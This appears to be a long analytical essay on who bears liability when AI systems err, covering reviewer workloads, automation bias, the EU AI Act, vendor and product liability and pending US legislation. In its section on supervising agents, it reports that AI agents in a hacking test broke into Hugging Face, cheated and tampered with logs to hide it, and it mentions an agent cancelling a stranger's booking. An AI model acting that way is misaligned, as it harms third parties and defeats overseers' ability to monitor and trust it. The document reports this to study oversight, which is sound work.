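In a recent Florida case, a jury put most of the blame on the human driver. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep paying attention. He was looking for his dropped phone when he ran a stop sign at 65 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing by the road. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

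Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It was the first time anyone had held Tesla partly liable for misuse of Autopilot, according to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025). The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Tesla's 33% came to $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owes about $243 million in total.

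McGee's 67% share comes to $86.43 million. He was not a defendant in this case because he had already settled a separate one with the plaintiffs. The judgment does not order anyone to pay his share.

The verdict may be overturned. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) blamed the crash entirely on McGee, whose foot on the accelerator was overriding the cruise control. It asked the judge to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or at least reduce the damages. She refused in February 2026 (Bolado, *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and on 9 November 2026 was still urging it to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*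 (2026), which supports Tesla, the issues on appeal are whether Florida law allows Tesla to be liable at all for a crash caused by a reckless driver and whether the punitive damages are lawful.

Most people could not come close to paying the driver's share even if Tesla had won its argument about the size of the award. Tesla said the compensatory damages should be no more than $69 million, and 67% of that is $46 million. At the jury's figure, the driver's share is $86.43 million, which would take more than 1,700 years to pay at $50,000 a year, ignoring interest. The sole trader's entire $300,000 would cover about a third of 1% of it. Many people have much less. In a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025, only 63% of American adults could cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent, according to Native Finance's *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation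 Pressures* (2026). That figure measures ready money rather than total wealth, but only someone with enormous wealth could pay the driver's share.

Tesla said in its motion that Angulo had "every right to full compensation from McGee", the driver. That may be legally correct, but the amount is $47 million, or 67% of Angulo's damages, and Angulo can collect only as much of it as McGee can pay.

The way courts divide fault can make this worse for victims. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm from generative AI, describes proportionate liability, under which each defendant pays only their own share. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on an AI user with no money and 30% on a rich deployer. The victim gets $30,000. The more the jury blames the user, the less the victim receives, even though the deployer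 could pay the full amount. The judgment in *Benavides* divided the compensatory damages in the same way. The plaintiffs will still receive more than their assessed losses if the punitive damages stand. If only the punitive damages are overturned, Tesla will pay a third of those losses, and the plaintiffs will have to rely on McGee's settlement for the rest.

*Benavides* shows that the damages for one person's share of fault can be much more than an ordinary person could pay. It doesn't show that AI let one person do more harm than before, because a distracted driver in a car without Autopilot could have killed someone in the same way. It is also weak evidence about deterrence. McGee was risking his own life, which should have been a better reason to watch the road than any lawsuit, and he still looked away. Someone who runs an agent on other people's accounts isn't in physical danger that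 would keep them alert.

The plaintiffs mostly argued that Tesla should have had better structural safeguards. They said it should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber of Commerce replied that these features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that weren't there and cause other crashes.

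### When the harm is small enough

If the likely harm stays within the person's means, min(L, y) equals L, so the person can pay for all of it. The model then gives no reason for anything beyond naming the responsible person, provided that victims can identify that person and bring a claim. The trader with $300,000 reaches that limit at 60 accounts. The harm from the Air Canada chatbot's mistake, and from most of the AI errors in the court filings, was also within the means of those responsible.

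Past that limit, the incentive to take care weakens gradually. The trader with 2,000 accounts would still pay up to $3,000 under strict liability, and up to $6,000 under negligence, for a precaution that halved the risk. That is enough for a few hours of testing or a daily cap on how many accounts the agent can change, and cheap steps like these may prevent a good share of the harm. In the model, judgment-proof people skip precautions that are expensive for them but cost little compared with the harm to everyone else.

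## When the output is more than the person can check

Suppose the sole trader with the AI agent inherits $20 million. Every client could now collect in full after an error, and the trader would have a strong financial reason to prevent one. But if the agent takes thousands of actions a day, the trader still won't have time to read most of them. Compensation also comes after the harm, which may be good enough for a trading loss but is much less adequate for a patient whose insurer wrongly refused to pay for urgent treatment.

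### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose an AI system produces N outputs a day, and a share e of them contain an error. A reviewer checks a share r of the outputs, picked at random, and catches a share d of the errors in the ones they check. The system makes N·e errors and the reviewer removes N·e·r·d of them, so the number that pass is

N · e · (1 − r · d)

If a system produces 5,000 outputs a day and 1% of them contain an error, there are 50 errors a day. A reviewer who spends only 2.4 minutes on each output can check 200 in an eight-hour day, or 4% of the total. Those 200 contain two errors on average. If the reviewer catches 70% of the errors in what they check, they remove 1.4 a day. The other 48.6 get through, 48 of them in outputs that nobody opened.

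| Arrangement | Errors made | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks 200 outputs and catches 70% | 50 | 48.6 |
| The reviewer catches every error in the 200 | 50 | 48 |
| The reviewer checks 400 and still catches 70% | 50 | 47.2 |
| 25 reviewers check all 5,000 and catch 70% | 50 | 15 |
| The AI makes half as many errors, with the original reviewer | 25 | 24.3 |

Threatening the reviewer can't achieve much here, because even a reviewer who made no mistakes would let 48 errors through. Halving the error rate prevents far more harm than doubling the reviewer's workload, but the reviewer usually can't control that rate.

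A reviewer catches more errors in the same hours by checking more outputs less thoroughly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how detection grows with effort by having an AI reviewer check AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one line of a statement, 48% with three lines and 100% with nine. At those rates, using 1,800 lookups to check 200 drafts completely would catch two of the 50 errors, while using one lookup on each of 1,800 drafts would catch nearly six. That would still miss 44, and a human would probably gain less from spreading out the checks, because they would have to get familiar with each new document first.

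The formula also leaves out a benefit of sampling. A reviewer who finds one error can look for its cause and repair it, which may prevent many others. In the first row of the table, the reviewer catches at least one error on about three days in four. Although correlated errors worsen the payment problem, they make this kind of checking easier because finding one can lead to all the rest. But the repair comes too late for people who have already received a faulty output, and the reviewer must be able to get the system changed.

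### What a reviewer needs

To prevent a harmful action, a reviewer needs information about it, time to examine it, the skill to recognise what is wrong, and the authority to stop it.

Sometimes nobody notices that information is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI systems review them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them places where he had deleted something. People have the same difficulty with a report that leaves out the one fact that matters. The lawyer in *Johnson v. Dunn* who signed citations without knowing they came from ChatGPT had a similar problem.

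Without enough time, the other three are of little use, as in Cigna's 1.2-second claim denials. Skill matters most when the error is subtle, for example when a brief misdescribes a real case.

A reviewer without authority can record a problem but can't prevent it. The reviewer also has to be able to use that authority early enough. In the Australian gym case, the user's order to restore the stranger's booking came too late.

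### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with all of these may accept a wrong output because a machine produced it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms: people miss problems the system did not flag, and they act on its wrong advice. Researchers knew about both in aviation long before today's AI.

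*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises two experiments on how people respond to wrong advice. In the first, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped, but even they rated more than half the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. In the second experiment, by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy whatever the label, which suggests that part of the problem is having any suggestion to rely on.

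A trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found much less harm. Pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without AI help, in a random order. AI help multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5. Accuracy fell after AI help in 32 of roughly 5,000 observations (0.6%), and the pathologist clearly adopted an AI error in only 12 of those.

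The two results conflict less than they seem to. The mammogram experiment measured what people do when the AI is wrong, while the pathology figure is a share of all observations, including those where the AI was right. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and people follow half of its errors, it causes them to make errors in only 0.5% of all cases. A hospital could reasonably accept that rate in exchange for better diagnoses overall. With 5,000 outputs a day, it would still mean 25 errors a day, even if somebody had looked at every output.

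Another experiment, *EduPanel* (2026), measured how well experts catch errors they are looking for. The researchers planted errors in a group of three AI agents' ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% when the planted rating was four points off, but only 29% when it was two points off. They also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, which protected them from its errors but meant they adopted its correct ratings only 16% of the time.

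At those rates, the reviewer with 200 outputs a day would, on average, catch about one of the two errors and object to about 20 outputs that were fine. Someone would then have to find the one good objection among about 21. False alarms should be rarer in tasks where the reviewer can look up the answer, such as checking a citation, because judging a teaching video is more subjective.

Some of what researchers call automation bias may come from people having no reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers earn more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks resembling their real work, and three more with that design found much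 weaker evidence. This is a point in favour of naming a responsible person.

Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. *Counting the Bandages* told its AI reviewer that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error lost ten hours. Checking all nine lines of a statement took 27 minutes, which was worth it only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. At a 1% error rate, a full check saves only six minutes on average. Better AI therefore gives a sensible reviewer less reason to check any one output, even if there are so many more outputs that the total number of errors rises.

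### Blame without control

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't supervise algorithms in the way these policies expect. He also thought the policies did harm, because the presence of a human made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight worked, before adopting it.

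In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how the human in such an arrangement absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the blame for both fell on operators who had been struggling with confusing automated systems.

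The reviewer with 5,000 outputs a day is an almost pure example of someone given more than they can check. If they must answer for every error, almost all the errors they are blamed for will be in outputs they had no time to open. George McGee, the driver in the Tesla case, is a much weaker example because he had his foot on the accelerator.

Elish's idea applies less well to people who choose the workload themselves. Unlike an employee who is given 2,000 accounts by a manager, a sole trader who starts an agent on that many chooses to do so, knowing they won't be able to read everything it does. It may be unfair to blame the trader for missing a particular error but still fair to blame them for starting the agent.

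### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. Under Article 14, providers (developers and others who put a system on the market) must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard their output or stop them. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

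The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties don't apply to someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the gym user would have had none.

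That list includes skill and authority, and Article 14 deals with information, but time is missing. Article 26 does not limit how many outputs one person may oversee, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, or that oversight at 1.2 seconds per decision is not effective. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the law puts the explicit duty about automation bias on providers, while deployers control the workload that helps cause it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to include a warning notice.

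Enforcement will also be hard, because one wrong decision rarely proves automation bias and a court may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions, which would at least expose the most extreme cases. Many companies seem to have thought little about this. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that teams asked for evidence of human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

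Neither article's oversight duties apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment moved this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not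 guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### Supervising thousands of agents

AI agents can produce far more than 5,000 outputs a day. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports how Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, described the incident to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during a test of their hacking ability. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test, partly by interfering with logs.

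*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter told the senators that detailed human supervision is often impossible because agents act so fast and in such volume, and that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This is an expert's judgement, and the Hugging Face case is an extreme example, but the numbers make it easy to believe. One person reading 70,000 messages at two minutes each would need about 290 eight-hour days, and some of the messages would have been deliberately misleading.

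Reading everything may not be enough either, because the reviewer may not be able to understand all of it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the same hearing that researchers had already seen a model reason in a mixture of English and something people could not fully understand.

Using AI to check AI is the best way to catch more errors with limited review time, because the reviewer no longer has to pick outputs at random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food-aid programme. It assumed that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that human reviewers correct 80% of those. Applied to 5,000 outputs with 50 detectable errors, those rates would give the reviewer 50 flags a day, 40 of them real. The reviewer would correct 32, so 18 errors would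 pass instead of 49, and the reviewer would check only a quarter as many outputs.

These rates are assumptions, and the result depends on the AI being able to detect the errors. In the simulation, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached their target with AI-guided review alone, depending on the rates assumed, and 24 to 27 did when reviewers also examined cases the AI had not flagged.

In Litvak's test, the best single AI system caught 71 of his 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93, because they often missed different errors. He did not measure false alarms, which could easily use up the time that the AI saves. If the checker wrongly flagged 4% of the correct outputs in the example, it would produce 198 false alarms a day, as many as the reviewer has time to read.

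AI checkers can also fail in ways that a careful person wouldn't. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how three outside investigators spent six days examining the Hugging Face incident. The transcripts were about as long as 10,000 novels, so the investigators used AI to read them, at a cost equivalent to $400,000. The AI analysts sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second concluded that the first might have been too harsh, partly because it misread the attacker's "approval from the board", which referred to the message board where the agents were plotting.

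The investigators did notice this, so human review of the AI's conclusions had some value. But a second AI system adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two checkers that each miss 30% of errors will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same errors.

### Should the person produce less?

One reply is that nobody has to produce 5,000 outputs a day. Someone who can check only 200 could produce only 200, and it would then be fair to hold them accountable for all of them.

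Liability can make people do this. Suppose each output earns $4 and each error costs its victim $500. At a 1% error rate, an unchecked output causes an average of $5 of harm, so someone who must pay for that harm loses $1 on it. Checking costs $2 of the reviewer's time and catches 70% of the errors, which cuts the average harm to $1.50. A checked output therefore costs $3.50 and earns a 50-cent profit. Under strict liability, a person with enough money to pay for the harm would stop at 200 outputs a day or hire more reviewers, even if nobody set a limit.

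Producing less isn't always better, though. If each output earned $6, the person could send out unchecked ones, compensate every victim in full and still make a profit. That seems fine for minor errors that money can put right, but it is much harder to defend when the errors are wrong diagnoses or wrongful arrests.

The incentive also depends on victims claiming. At $4 an output, sending out unchecked work becomes profitable once fewer than 80% of victims claim successfully, and many victims of an AI error will never learn of it. Negligence law is less likely to reduce the volume, as the trader's case showed. Court filings are an exception because judges treat filing an unchecked citation as a breach in itself, so a lawyer who obeys the rule can't file more than they can check.

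Competition can prevent a careful person from slowing down to check. A rival that expects never to pay for its errors can sell unchecked outputs for $3 each, while a checked output costs $3.50. The careful producer then loses any customers who can't see the difference or won't pay for it. If every producer had to pay for its errors, the rival's costs would include $5 of harm per output, and it could not keep selling at $3. So competition defeats liability mainly where some producers escape it, for example because they have no money or operate abroad.

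Senator Joni Ernst made the international version of this argument at the September hearing, saying that China would not pause if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate freely. So people who say that competition leaves them no choice may be wrong about what their competitors would do.

An employer's targets are harder to resist. A salaried employee who must clear 5,000 outputs a day saves no money by clearing fewer and may lose their job. A purely self-interested employee would slow down only if errors were more likely than a missed target to get them dismissed. Since most errors pass unnoticed and a missed target shows up the same day, naming this employee as the responsible person won't reduce the volume. The employer can lower the target, but has a financial reason to do so only if it must pay for the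 errors.

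## Making employers, deployers and developers liable

Employers already have to pay for many of their employees' errors. If an employee who must clear 5,000 AI outputs a day carelessly approves one that harms a customer, the employer is vicariously liable, so the customer can sue it. The usual reasons for this old rule apply well to AI. An organisation generally has more money than any of its staff, sets the pace of their work, and can redesign the system that produced the error.

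The law sometimes exempts individual employees from liability. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* discusses *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold supervisors personally liable for job discrimination. The judges worried about exposing employees with limited resources to liability, so victims have to sue the employer.

### Employers and deployers

Vicarious liability covers employees but mostly not independent contractors. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, counts someone as an employee if the employer controls how they do the work or has the right to. A company that never checks how its staff use AI still has that right, so failing to check doesn't protect it. A freelancer who runs an AI agent for several clients is more likely to be a contractor, and people harmed by the agent may have nobody but the freelancer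 to sue.

Vicarious liability also requires that the employee did something wrong. An employee who carefully reads 200 of the 5,000 outputs they are responsible for may have done everything a reasonable person could, in which case the employer is not vicariously liable. The vicarious claim therefore gets weaker as the workload becomes less manageable.

The victim then has to show that the organisation itself was negligent, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt*. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

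B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose again that 1% of the 5,000 outputs contain an error and each error costs a customer $500, or $25,000 a day in total. Checking every output at $2 each would cost $10,000 a day. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors, that would prevent $17,500 of harm, so a company that employs one reviewer instead of 25 is negligent even if the reviewer isn't.

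If each check cost $4, checking everything would cost $20,000, more than the harm it would prevent. Unless the company had ignored some cheaper precaution, it would owe nothing and its customers would bear the full $25,000 a day. Courts seldom have figures this clear, so their decisions depend heavily on what other companies do.

### Vendors and *Mobley v. Workday*

Many organisations buy their decision systems from a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. The federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that Workday was an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it.

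In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim that the software had a discriminatory effect to proceed. She reasoned that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The alleged agent is the company that supplies the software, so the ruling is consistent with DeMott's point that a program can't be an agent in law.

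The agency theory is hard to apply to Workday because an agent acts under the principal's control, and employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate. Chang replies that employers keep the right to control the work, since they can switch features off, audit the results, override individual decisions or end the contract. That may satisfy the legal test, but an employer who has never seen the rules will often not know when to override a decision. The vendor is better placed to correct the cause of bad decisions, which is a good reason to make it liable whether or not it counts as an agent. Chang would exempt vendors that only supply a tool, such as a database that doesn't score anyone.

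In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide group claim for age discrimination. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, far more than any recruiter could check or pay for. According to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, a June 2026 ruling also let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may penalise things like employment gaps.

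No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated, and proving it may be hard. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that in May a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs' request to compel two key categories of evidence. The agency theory depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination law, so it won't help someone who loses money to a faulty trading agent.

### Defective products

Companies that sell defective products are often strictly liable for the harm those products cause, even to people who never bought anything from them. American courts have not settled whether AI is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). In suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT can't be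 a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). It was still seeking dismissal in late November (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not at fault. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows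 that a defect is likely.

However, the directive compensates individuals only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it wouldn't help a trading agent's 2,000 clients or a European in Derek Mobley's position. A developer can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, which could matter a good deal when agents behave in new ways. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but has withdrawn it, as AIhub notes.

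In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill with a similar purpose in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let victims sue a developer in federal court if they could prove that one of these caused their harm:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. The developer failed to take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
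3. The system did not match an express promise the developer had made about it.
4. The system was in a defective condition when sold, and was unreasonably dangerous when used, or misused, in a foreseeable way.

Under the fourth test, the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". The bill also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so the trader's clients could at least bring a claim.

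A claimant who alleges a defective design must normally prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable, safer design. The clause containing this requirement refers to the first test but uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from the fourth, so courts would have to decide whether the requirement applies to both. If it does, the strict route would be much less strict in practice.

Deployers would be liable as if they were developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They would also take on the liability of a developer that was insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise out of reach. This helps victims if the deployer is a bank or a hospital. But the bill's definition of a deployer includes anyone using AI for personal purposes. Someone who ran an unreachable foreign company's model at home could owe everything the company would have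 owed, and would probably be unable to pay it.

### Agents that hack

Hawley announced another bill with Senator Chris Murphy on 1 October 2026, the day after the Senate hearing on hacking by AI agents. The AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, with different standards for operators and developers. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

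The developer's standard is much closer to ordinary negligence, and any company that tests its models for hacking ability has reason to know what they can do. This standard looks tougher than the one Hawley had previewed that week. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as wanting to make companies liable for designing agents "in a reckless fashion" and users liable for reckless deployment.

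The bill addresses a gap in existing hacking laws, which generally require intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that this requirement could limit the laws' use against companies whose agents break into systems unprompted, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The nonprofit LASST is already suing OpenAI under California's computer fraud law, Dickinson Wright reports, so courts may rule on the problem before Congress acts.

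Still, the bill concerns only hacking and would do little for people with small losses. Private claims under the federal hacking law currently require at least $5,000 of loss, far more than a place in a gym class is worth. The bill's prospects are also doubtful, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that on 7 October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers in general.

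### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, assisted mass shooters and addicted children, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. The state is suing under consumer protection law and for negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance. It seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

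Nine of the ten counts name Altman as well as the company. Executives aren't normally liable for their company's debts, but they can be liable for wrongs they personally take part in. The complaint therefore alleges that Altman chose which features went into ChatGPT and pushed out the ChatGPT-4o model without sufficient safety review.

Altman's money would add little to what a company the complaint values at over $850 billion could pay, so the main reason to name him must be deterrence. Unlike a reviewer with 5,000 outputs to clear, he could also change the product. If the allegations are true, it makes sense to hold him responsible in addition to holding the company liable. It would make less sense if the state were blaming him only because he is famous.

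The case is at an early stage. A federal judge returned it to the state courts in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Unlike damages, such an injunction would take effect before further harm occurs.

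### Strict liability or negligence?

Florida pleads both strict liability and negligence because it is unclear which one the courts will accept. If Calo is right that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, plaintiffs will have to show that the company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Axios calls this a higher bar, especially while people are still working out what reasonable AI safety practices are. At the September hearing, Ohm encouraged Congress to impose strict liability on developers.

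Shavell's model partly supports Ohm. Strict liability gives the right incentives to companies that can pay for the harm they cause, and the largest developers can pay for most ordinary accidents. Under strict liability, they would have a reason to take precautions that no court would think to demand, and to withhold a system whose remaining risks exceeded its benefits. Victims wouldn't have to reconstruct what happened inside the company. The argument is weaker for a start-up with little money, which may take more care under a negligence rule.

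A developer of a general-purpose model, however, can't see or control most of what people do with it. If the developer always paid for the harm, users and deployers would have less reason to be careful. The AI LEAD Act therefore makes deployers liable for intentional misuse and excuses developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. Several senators at the hearing also worried that regulation would help China, though a liability rule could apply equally to Chinese systems sold in America if a court could enforce it against their makers.

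The two sides are closer than they sound, because strict *product* liability still requires a defect. When an agent breaks into a server, a court will probably find one easily. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compared such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. The AI LEAD Act would allow a similar inference. A defect is harder to establish when the error is an ordinary one. A system that gets 1% of diagnoses wrong may be better than the doctors it assists, and a court could reasonably decide that it isn't defective. The patients in that 1% would then go uncompensated under either rule. Only liability for all harm, whether or not the product is defective, would cover them, and neither the directive nor the AI LEAD Act imposes it.

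### Contracts that push liability back

While legislators try to make developers liable, some suppliers are writing contracts that shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Other software contracts cap what the supplier can owe, often at an amount tied to the fees the customer has paid.

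A liability cap can weaken a supplier's incentive to prevent harm as much as poverty does in Shavell's model. Suppose the trader with 2,000 clients pays a supplier $20,000 a year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a fault in the supplier's agent costs the clients $10 million, the trader can recover at most $20,000, or 0.2%, from the supplier. Under this contract, a rich supplier has no more reason to prevent the fault than one that owns only $20,000. The supplier may also lose customers and reputation, but those losses don't necessarily grow with the harm.

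Suppliers have reasonable grounds for such terms. The customer decides what the agent can access and how many accounts it manages, and a supplier that had to cover every possible use would charge careful customers for the risks taken by careless ones. If the customer is a large bank, the contract moves the loss to another company that can pay it. The arrangement fails when the customer is a small business, which can neither negotiate the terms nor pay for the harm.

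A contract also can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. The trader's clients could still sue the supplier directly if the law gave them a claim. The supplier can ask its customer to promise to reimburse it for such claims, but this protects the supplier only up to the amount the customer can pay.

Under the AI LEAD Act, terms in developers' contracts with deployers and in standard terms and conditions would be unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability for the harms the Act covers. The EU directive likewise forbids companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people. Suppliers could still raise prices to cover the extra liability under either measure, but customers would then have a reason to compare how safe the products are.

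### Tracing the human choices

When several companies and a user contributed to the harm, a court needs a way to establish who did what. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposed one in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he divides the human choices behind an AI system into five layers: the objective it should optimise, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and monitoring and repair after release. At each layer he asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility under existing law.

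Applying Hilbert's layers to the Australian gym case raises better questions than whether the user or the AI was responsible. Did the developer train the model to finish tasks without enough regard for other people? Why did OpenClaw let the agent cancel a booking without asking first? Should the user have expected trouble when he asked to move up the list? But because the layers follow the life of the AI system, they have no obvious place for the company whose booking software had the broken authorisation, and a court would have to add it.

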